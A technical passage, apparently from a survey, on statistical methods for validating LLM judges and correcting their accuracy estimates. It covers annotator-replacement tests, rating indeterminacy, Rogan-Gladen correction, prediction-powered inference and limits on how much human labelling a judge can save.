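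This test can also make a judge look better than it is when most labels are the same. On SummEval's consistency criterion, people gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5. The small model Mistral 7B passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across all the criteria correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight to correct for this.

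### Testing with different annotators and limited labels

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the outputs, which is often impractical in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version without this requirement. For each output, it draws three human labels and replaces one at random with the judge's. It then compares agreement in the all-human and mixed panels, using a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

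The program repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the outputs. The judge passes if there is 95% confidence that replacing a person with it increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement in the mixed panel must stay below 0.44, which means agreement must stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95 (47%), though some of the increase may be luck because each judge had several attempts on the same outputs. The task mattered most, with every judge passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on four other datasets. On one of these four, about loneliness,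 agreement was 0.90 among people but no higher than 0.61 when a judge replaced one of them.

Omar and colleagues checked the test itself using a set of images with known correct labels. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test means little when human labelers hardly agree with each other, because replacing one of them with a judge then makes little difference. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

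About 100 outputs are often enough for either test, but they give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 outputs, its true rate of agreement could be from about 83% to 94%. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) reduces this uncertainty by choosing more carefully which outputs people label. Other language models first score all the outputs. A program then draws 20 random samples of outputs, and people label only the sample on which the judge's agreement with these models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set.

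Compared with random selection, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. It assumes that a sample typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

### When people are inconsistent

All these tests use human labels as the standard, but people make mistakes and disagree with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people also contradict themselves. When the order of two answers of similar quality was swapped, people gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs. The best LLM judges were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs.

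Feng and colleagues therefore propose testing judges without human labels. They check whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when the order of the answers changes, and whether its preferences among six answers form a consistent ranking. Across 13 models, these measures correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two labelled benchmarks. Checking consistency costs less than collecting human labels and can screen out poor judges, but it can't replace those labels, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

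The right response to disagreement between human labelers depends on its cause. If one person overlooked a mistake, labels from several people will usually reveal it. If the rubric is vague, the developer can rewrite it. Sometimes groups of people hold different views. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed only the larger of two groups usually passed the test. They recommend testing the judge against each group separately if it is supposed to represent both.

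### When more than one rating is reasonable

Even one careful person may find two ratings of an item defensible. For example, a comment may be a friendly joke in one context and an insult in another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that making people choose a single rating in such cases can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge.

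An invented example shows how this happens. Ten people and two judges, each run ten times, decide whether a comment is toxic:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Toxic" votes if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

When people think both ratings are reasonable, they choose "not toxic", while Judge A chooses "toxic". The usual method treats the majority vote, here "not toxic", as the correct label, so Judge B appears right and Judge A wrong. But Judge A interprets the comment the same way people do, and differs only in which rating it chooses when both are reasonable.

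Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, express the forced-choice votes on an item as:

O = F × E × θ

Here O is the share of votes for each rating, and θ is the share of people who would endorse each set of ratings after careful thought. E describes how lapses of attention change those sets, and F describes how people choose one rating from a set. In the example, two people sure that the comment is toxic and eight sure that it isn't would produce the same votes as the people in the table, so you can't tell from the votes alone how many people thought both ratings were reasonable.

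Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to select every rating they consider reasonable, then recording the share of people who selected each one. In the example, the shares are 0.7 for "toxic" and 0.8 for "not toxic", which add up to more than 1 because five people selected both. The judge answers the same question several times, and the developer calculates the average squared difference between its shares and people's. Judge A's shares are identical to people's, so its error is 0. Judge B's shares are 0.2 and 0.9, so its error is ((0.7 − 0.2)² + (0.8 − 0.9)²) / 2, or 0.13. The method therefore correctly ranks Judge A above Judge B.

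A simpler option is to add a "maybe" rating and tell people to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, this collects the same information.

In the earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by theirs. A summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, describes later experiments with nine models and eleven rating tasks. In those experiments, according to the summary, forced-choice measures also selected weaker judges.

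The way people give their ratings can also change the fault rate a developer is trying to measure. In the example, the comment is rated "not toxic" by eight votes to two, but seven of the ten people consider "toxic" a reasonable rating. If the developer counts a comment as a fault when at least half of people could reasonably call it toxic, this one is a fault. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. The developer has to choose it before estimating how often a system fails, because even perfectly careful human labels can't determine where it should be.

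## Turning judge scores into an accuracy estimate

A calibration set, which contains outputs with both human labels and judge verdicts, shows how often a judge accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. With those two error rates, a developer can calculate the score the judge would give a system of any true accuracy, then work backwards from a system's observed score to estimate its accuracy. A small mistake in either error rate can shift that estimate by more than the effect the developer wants to measure.

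### How an imperfect judge distorts accuracy

A judge passes correct outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, q1. It passes faulty ones at a rate of 1 − q0, where q0 is its specificity. If a share θ of the outputs is correct, the judge's average score is:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al.) uses a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (q0 = 0.7), so it accepts the other 30%. A model that is right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. The first score is 10 points too high and the second is 6 points too low, so the gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 24.

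Rearranging the equation gives p = J × θ + (1 − q0), where J = q0 + q1 − 1 is the shrinking factor from the earlier sections, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and faulty outputs equally often. Here J is 0.6, and scores range from 30% for a model that is always wrong to 90% for one that is always right. The score equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. The same equation applies to win rates, with θ as the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given model.

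When Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels. That interval accounts for chance in which outputs the developer sampled, but not for the judge's errors.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

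Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It turns the 60% above back into 50% and the 84% back into 90%.

In practice, the developer has to estimate q0 and q1. Suppose a judge passes 8,400 of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 400 drawn at random from the same source:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
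|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 322 | 28 | 350 |
| Human fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

The estimated sensitivity is 322/350, or 0.92, and the estimated specificity is 40/50, or 0.80. The corrected accuracy is (0.84 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.72, or 88.9%.

The size of the correction depends on how common the outcome is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Among pairs that included a human reviewer, it found matches in roughly 5% to 8% of cases. The formula corrects 5% to about 2%, so more than half of the matches at that rate were probably false. Among pairs of AI reviewers, the judge found matches in about 20% of cases, and the correction changed this by less than a percentage point.

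The correction also works for scales with more than two grades, but the developer needs to know how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. A six-point scale requires 36 of these rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that tended to avoid extreme grades when rating 1,000 conference papers. The judge gave "weak accept" to an average of 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. Each grade needs enough calibration items, so a developer may have to merge rare grades.

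### The confidence interval

The corrected figure is uncertain because the developer has estimated three quantities from samples: the judge's score, its sensitivity and its specificity. Lee and colleagues combine them in one variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of test outputs, m0 the number of faulty calibration outputs and m1 the number of correct ones. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. To make the interval more reliable with small samples, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each group of calibration outputs, adjust the test score in a similar way and shift the interval's centre slightly. They also cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

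In the example, the corrected interval runs from 84.7% to 93.0%. The usual interval around the raw score runs from 83.3% to 84.7%, which looks far more precise but lies almost entirely outside the corrected one. The 10,000 judge verdicts contribute only about 6% of the corrected figure's variance. Nearly all the rest comes from the 400 calibration outputs, so having the judge grade a million outputs would barely narrow the corrected interval.

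A developer can therefore choose the interval's width in advance and work out how many labels to collect. Lee and colleagues give an example using the judge with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.7, a very large test set and a raw score of 30%. They say an interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 calibration items. But their published formula requires about 180 correct and 180 faulty items. With only 100 of each, it gives an interval from 0% to 13%.

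The example is also favourable, because a raw score of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, so the cutoff at zero removes half of the interval. If the same judge gave a raw score of 60%, the interval from 200 items would be about 18 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 650 items.

Choosing the right mix of calibration items makes the interval narrower for the same number of labels. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best mix is approximately:

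m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

For the same judge and a raw score of 84%, the ratio is about 0.33, so 200 items should include about 150 correct outputs and 50 faulty ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 of each first to get rough error rates for this calculation. The developer has to sort the items by their human labels, because picking extra items that the judge failed would distort both error rates.

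To test the method on real data, Lee and colleagues estimated how often people on the Chatbot Arena website preferred each of six older models. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and a tenth of the human votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

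Removing bias in this way can therefore make a ranking worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. But GPT-4.1's raw scores were already right in 86% of splits, and correcting them reduced this to 46% because the estimated error rates added noise. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

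### Why high accuracy is hard to confirm

The correction is most fragile for the systems that developers most want to make claims about. The judge in the first section's example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. When 99% of outputs are correct, it passes 94.15%, and the correction recovers the 99%:

(0.9415 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.99

If the developer estimates the sensitivity as 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected accuracy becomes 0.8415 / 0.84, or 100.2%, which implies an impossible negative fault rate. If the estimate is 0.96, the corrected accuracy becomes 97.8%, which implies a fault rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate of 1%.

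Errors of this size are normal. If the calibration set contains 200 correct outputs, the estimated sensitivity will typically be off by about 1.5 points. Even if the specificity were known exactly and the test set were unlimited, the corrected accuracy would exceed 100% about three times in ten, and capping it at 100% would not make it more accurate.

Errors in specificity matter much less here. If the developer estimated specificity as 0.80 instead of 0.90, the corrected accuracy would still be 98.9%. In general, a small error in sensitivity shifts the corrected accuracy by θ/J times the size of the error, while the multiplier for a small error in specificity is (1 − θ)/J, so specificity matters more for a system that is usually wrong.

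The correction can also fail when a judge misses most faults. In one batch, the ordering chatbot's automated gate flagged nothing despite confirmed defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction is possible when a gate flags nothing. The formula then returns a fault rate of zero if the gate's false-flag rate is zero, however many faults it misses, and a negative fault rate otherwise.

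Zhang and colleagues also calculated that if such a gate flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. They treat this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because the formula uses the share of defective conversation turns that the gate catches, but they had measured the share of defect patterns it caught.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a few reliable labels with many predictions. For a judge, it works like this:

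estimate = judge's average on the test set + (human average − judge's average) on the calibration set

In the example, people passed 350 of the 400 calibration outputs, or 87.5%, and the judge passed 332, or 83%. The judge's pass rate was therefore 4.5 percentage points too low. Adding this to its score of 84% on the test set gives an estimate of 88.5%. The method also works directly with scores on a scale, since it uses only averages.

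A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's test average − judge's calibration average)

If λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI. If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. The method chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is:

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p)]

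Here m is the number of calibration outputs. In the example, λ is about 0.54 and the estimate is 88.0%. These are the results of all the methods on the same data:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 84.0% | 83.3–84.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 88.9% | 84.7–93.0% |
| PPI | 88.5% | 85.4–91.6% |
| PPI++ | 88.0% | 85.5–90.6% |
| The 400 human labels alone | 87.5% | 84.3–90.7% |

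The Rogan-Gladen interval is the widest because the method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the human pass rate on a random sample, 87.5%, as direct evidence of the system's accuracy. PPI and PPI++ do, but PPI++ still improves only modestly on the human labels alone. The next section explains why the possible gain is limited.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, PPI never has a higher variance than Rogan-Gladen. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best choice of λ has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve with this kind of data. Both results assume that the calibration outputs are a random sample of the outputs the developer wants to measure.

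The difference is greatest when the judge is weak. As J approaches zero, Rogan-Gladen divides by a number close to zero and its interval becomes very wide, while PPI++ reduces λ and relies on the human labels instead. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes (fewer than 50 per pair) for calibration. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals with Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about which chatbot people preferred. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++, which is still too wide for a precise answer.

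The choice of estimator also matters at high accuracy. If the judge from the fragile example grades a very large test set on which true accuracy is 99%, and humans label 200 randomly chosen outputs, Chen and colleagues' formulas give margins of error of about ±3.6 percentage points for Rogan-Gladen, ±3.0 for PPI and ±1.3 for PPI++. These margins are rough because the 200 labelled outputs would contain only about two faults, but they show why PPI++ is the better default when the calibration sample is random.

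A third approach accepts some bias to reduce the variance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen and colleagues find the combination of accuracy and judge error rates that best explains both the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They restrict the error rates to a range that the calibration set makes plausible, normally a 75% interval. This stops a handful of unusual labels from producing an extreme result, and the range widens automatically when there are few labels.

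Shen and colleagues report an average squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, if the true error rates lie outside the chosen range, restricting them to that range biases the estimate.

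### When the calibration data differ from the test data

Rogan-Gladen works when the developer has added faulty outputs to the calibration set, but ordinary PPI doesn't. Suppose the calibration set for the judge above is half correct and half faulty. People pass 50% of it and the judge passes 52.5%, so PPI subtracts 2.5 points from the judge's score on the test data. If the test data are 99% correct, the judge's score is 94.15%, which is already too low, and PPI lowers it to 91.65%. PPI++ gives about 85% because it relies more heavily on the average human label in the calibration set, which is 50%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct figure of 99%.

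Rogan-Gladen takes only the error rates from the calibration set, not the share of correct outputs. This makes it less precise but also protects it here. If the developer knows the probability with which each output entered the calibration set, they can correct the PPI estimate by weighting the labels accordingly. Otherwise, PPI needs a fresh random sample.

But Rogan-Gladen still requires the judge to have the same error rates on the calibration and test sets. Lee and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased when the two sets differ, but this holds only for differences in the share of correct outputs. They acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change the judge's error rates. They suggest a developer could estimate error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correct each group's score, and combine the results. Each group would need its own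 calibration items.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can go badly wrong when the items differ in difficulty. Seven judges chose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. The researchers estimated each judge's error rates on the full test set, then used those rates to correct its overall accuracy and its accuracy on four kinds of error. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 exceeded 100%. For example, GPT-4o mini chose correctly in 95% of the pairs where the worse answer left out something important, and the correction raised this to 174%.

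In 28 of those 30 cases, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so the cause wasn't a shortage of calibration data. Li and colleagues explain that the items for the four kinds of error were easier than the full set, so the estimated error rates were too high for them. They kept the raw accuracies as their main results. An accuracy of 174% is obviously wrong, but the same mistake could turn 70% into 80% without anyone noticing.

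### Reusing one model's calibration for another

Labelling a new calibration set for every model is expensive, so developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions with written reasoning. The judge saw the reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. The paper used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

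On the 717 biology questions, Gemma was truly the better model. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 |

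(The gaps don't always match the individual figures exactly, because Fiedler calculated each from repeated resampling.)

The raw scores wrongly put Gemma behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the false gap. The 95% interval for the corrected gap, from −49.3 to −19.4 points, excluded any advantage for Gemma, including the true one. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern, with a raw gap of −11.5 points and a corrected gap of −21.8.

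A shared correction could never have fixed this. It assumes that the judge shrank the true gap by the factor J, as in the earlier sections, and simply reverses this:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

Dividing the gap by a J between 0 and 1 enlarges it without changing its sign, and a lower J enlarges it more. With Qwen's J of 0.382, the gap of −12.7 points became about −33 points.

The judge's error rates were very different for the two models. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.382 for Qwen and 0.094 for Gemma, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers were little better than chance. Some of this difference may come from the test, because the judge graded the reasoning while the answer key covered only the final letter. If the judge failed a correct answer for poor reasoning, that would count as a judge error.

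Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the Rogan-Gladen interval too wide to be useful. The estimated gap became −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was almost three times the true gap, which fell outside its interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points. The random split may explain part of this error. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, and Gemma may have done unusually well on the calibration questions.

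Fiedler recommends checking each model's J, and the difference between the two values, before sharing calibration. This check would have prevented the mistake in biology, where the difference was clearly not zero. It would not have prevented it in mathematics, where the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero. The true accuracy gap in mathematics was 0.3 points, but sharing Qwen's calibration gave estimated gaps of −8.9 and −5.7 points with the two judges, and both intervals excluded zero. With the same number of labels per model as in the table, PPI++ gave estimates of −0.7 and −0.4 points, and its intervals included the true gap.

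Even an equal J doesn't justify sharing. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 on one model's outputs, and the reverse on another's. J is 0.80 for both. If both models are 90% accurate, the judge scores the first at 87% and the second at 77%. Developers should therefore compare each of the two error rates as well as J.

A comparison can also look accurate when the individual scores are far off. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores were 72.3% for Gemma and 69.8% for Qwen, while their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The raw gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6 only because the two errors happened to be almost equal. A developer who had checked only how well the judge compared models could have published an accuracy figure 39 points too high.

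### What a reported figure has to state

A reader needs enough information to redo the calculation and judge whether the calibration applies. For the invented example, a short statement could provide most of it:

> The PPI++ estimate of accuracy is 88.0% (95% interval 85.5–90.6%). The raw judge score was 84.0% on 10,000 outputs. People labelled another 400 randomly chosen outputs from the same system. The judge passed 92% of the 350 correct ones (interval 89–94%) and failed 80% of the 50 faulty ones (interval 67–89%).

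The developer should also report the judge's model version, its prompt, and who did the labelling. Giving the raw score next to the corrected one, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does, lets readers see how much the correction changes the score. Raw agreement or kappa can't replace the two error rates, because neither shows in which direction the judge errs.

The report should also state whether the interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test outputs, the choice of calibration outputs, variation between judge runs, or some combination of these. The interval in the example reflects the first two. No interval of this kind accounts for mistakes in the human labels or for a calibration set that doesn't represent the system's real use.

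When developers compare models, Fiedler asks them to state whether the models shared a calibration set and, if so, to justify sharing it. They should report J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. If both models answered the same questions, developers should keep each pair of answers together when calculating the interval for the difference, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

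The developer should choose the correction method before seeing the results. In the biology test, the methods gave gaps from −33 to +15 points, so someone who picked a method afterwards could have supported either model. When J is low or the error rates differ between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable answer. With Mistral Large on biology, none of these methods would have given the developer a reliable gap to report.

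## How much human labelling a judge can save

In the previous section's example, adding 10,000 judge verdicts to 400 human labels narrowed the interval only from 6.4 points to 5.1. About 650 human labels without a judge would have narrowed it about as much. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, 100 human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most 200 human labels.

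### What 85% agreement allows

A developer might hope to skip the human labels once a judge agrees with people often enough. But if raw agreement is r, the judge's average score can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction, because all the disagreements may be mistakes of the same kind. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of each of two models' outputs:

| | True accuracy | Judge's mistakes per 100 outputs | Judge's score |
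|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | Passes 15 faulty outputs | 75% |
| Model B | 89% | Fails 15 correct outputs | 74% |

A judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time on each of two models can give the lower score to a model that is 29 points better. If the agreement rate is r, the judge is guaranteed to rank the models correctly only when their true accuracies differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), which is 30 points at 85% agreement. For models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% on both.

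This is the worst case, but something like it can happen when a weaker model judges stronger ones. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models correct when they agree with it. A model that gets those 80 and 5 more right is 85% accurate, but it scores 95% because it also agrees with the judge on the 15 that both get wrong. A model that gets the 80 and 15 more right is 95% accurate but scores only 85%. Each extra correct answer lowers the score by a point, so the judge ranks these models in reverse order of accuracy.

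Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. As a judge, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, got the order of ten leading models from 2024 badly wrong. A simulated judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions ranked them almost perfectly, because its errors were random and so didn't favour any model.

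### The sample efficiency factor

Since agreement guarantees so little, the developer needs some human labels. Dorner and colleagues measure what the judge adds to them with the *sample efficiency factor*. This is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge, divided by the number the developer actually used. Its upper limit is:

sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

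Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores on the evaluated model's outputs. Its square is the share of the variation in true scores that the verdicts account for. A large number of verdicts can remove that share of the sampling error, but only more human labels can reduce the rest. In the previous section's notation, for pass-or-fail verdicts:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

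In the 400-label example, ρ² is about 0.40, so the limit is 1.67. The 10,000 verdicts already give 1.63, so a million more would add almost nothing.

The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be with given data. The developer doesn't know the model's accuracy or the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Outputs without human labels show only the judge's pass rate, which many combinations of these three numbers could produce. For example, a pass rate of 84% could come from a perfect judge and an 84% accurate model, or from a lenient judge and a worse model. The developer needs the labelled outputs to tell which is true. Dorner and colleagues found that the bound equals the variance of PPI++ with the best choice of λ, so no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples.

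High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. If a model is 90% accurate and the judge passes a random 90% of its outputs, the judge agrees with the human labels 82% of the time and its average score is exactly right. But ρ is zero, so the verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed. The developer can't rely on the judge's average alone, because without labels nobody would know that it was right.

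The formula also shows why a judge that is good at finding faults can be of little help in measuring accuracy. The judge in the first section's example cut the work of finding faults from 333 hours to about 20. On that system, which is 99% accurate, ρ² is only 0.13 and the factor is 1.15, so the judge saves about 13% of the labels needed to measure accuracy. If the same judge graded a prototype that was right half the time, the factor could reach 3.6.

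### Why the limit is two

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100, so it makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, it flags all 10 faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10 correct ones. The 80 outputs it passes are then all correct, and half of the 20 it flags are faulty.

Before the judge's verdict, the variance of an output's true score is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Afterwards, only the flagged fifth of outputs are still uncertain, and the average variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. The verdicts remove 44% of the variance, so ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the model and judge are both right 99% of the time, the factor is 1.98, and it approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%.

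The full proof shows that no other pattern of mistakes can exceed this limit. It writes ρ² in terms of the model's accuracy, the judge's agreement and the judge's specificity. For a given accuracy and agreement, ρ² is highest when the judge misses every fault or catches every fault. If it misses every fault, ρ² is at most 1/9 and the factor is at most 1.125. If it catches every fault, ρ² is below one half as long as agreement is no higher than accuracy.

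If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, where ε is between 0 and 1, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore reduce it by up to a factor of four.

To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 points, a developer needs about 860 human labels without a judge. A judge no more accurate than the model could reduce this to 480 at best. These labels cover only one model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* showed that a judge's error rates can differ too much between models for them to share a calibration set.

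### Savings in experiments

Real judges usually save less labelling than the limit allows. In the MMLU experiment, Dorner and colleagues had each judge model answer the questions and used its answers in place of the answer key. The factor stayed below 2, and often well below it, for almost every combination of judge and evaluated model, including some in which the judge was the stronger model. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, for which the factor exceeded 2 when the leading models of the time were the judges.

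On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and the experts' majority vote was treated as the correct result. The factor by which the judge reduced the human labelling needed came close to 2 for some of the six chatbots but never reached 2. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

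The theorem applies to newer models as well as these old ones. A newer judge helps only if it is accurate compared with the model it grades, and the graded models have improved too. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's error rates as a judge against people's votes between three pairs of chatbots. Even for the pair it judged best, those rates imply that it would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of only about 1.3.

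Li extended the analysis in 2026 to the comparison of two agents or two versions of an agent. These are the average limits on the factor:

| Task | Measuring one agent's success rate | Measuring the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| Using websites | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Fixing software | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Airline customer service | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| Retail customer service | 1.16 | 1.07 |

The judge helps less with comparisons because two agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks on which their results differ say anything about which is better. Li derives a formula for this loss, which applies when the judge has the same error rates on both agents and the two are similarly variable:

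gain for the difference = gain for one agent × (1 − r) / (1 − e)

The gain is the factor minus 1, r is the correlation between the two agents' results, and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two agents. For the software tasks, r averaged about 0.6, so the gain would shrink by about 60% if the judge's errors on the two agents were unrelated. It shrinks less when the same tasks are hard to judge for both agents, because some of the judge's errors then cancel.

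When Li compared two versions on 80 tasks using only the results of the software's own tests, the 95% interval for the difference averaged 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2 points, while ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8. Averaging the verdicts of three judges raised the factor from 1.08 to 1.15, but tripled the cost of judging.

### Is checking easier than answering?

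The limit of two doesn't apply if judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Many researchers assume that it is. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, describe a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that models can often recognise a correct answer they couldn't have produced. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) similarly says that pairwise comparisons are popular because "verification is simpler than generation".

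Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation is easier than solving it, and a reference answer can reduce grading a hard question to a simple comparison. But a judge that only reads an answer may have to solve much of the problem itself.

Li's coding study is strong evidence of this difficulty. Its three judges, which couldn't run any code, passed 40% to 66% of a typical agent's failed fixes and rejected 10% to 22% of its working ones. They had more trouble telling good fixes from bad ones when the agents were stronger, which is when developers most need help. Li found the same pattern in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent.

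Some of these apparent mistakes could have been errors in the software tests. To check, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the fixes with access to the project's own solution. It disputed the test result for 23% of the sampled fixes that failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. But adjusting for these disputes lowered the judges' average rate of accepting bad fixes by only 2 to 4 points, so faulty tests explain little of the problem. GPT-5.5 may have made some of the same mistakes as the judges.

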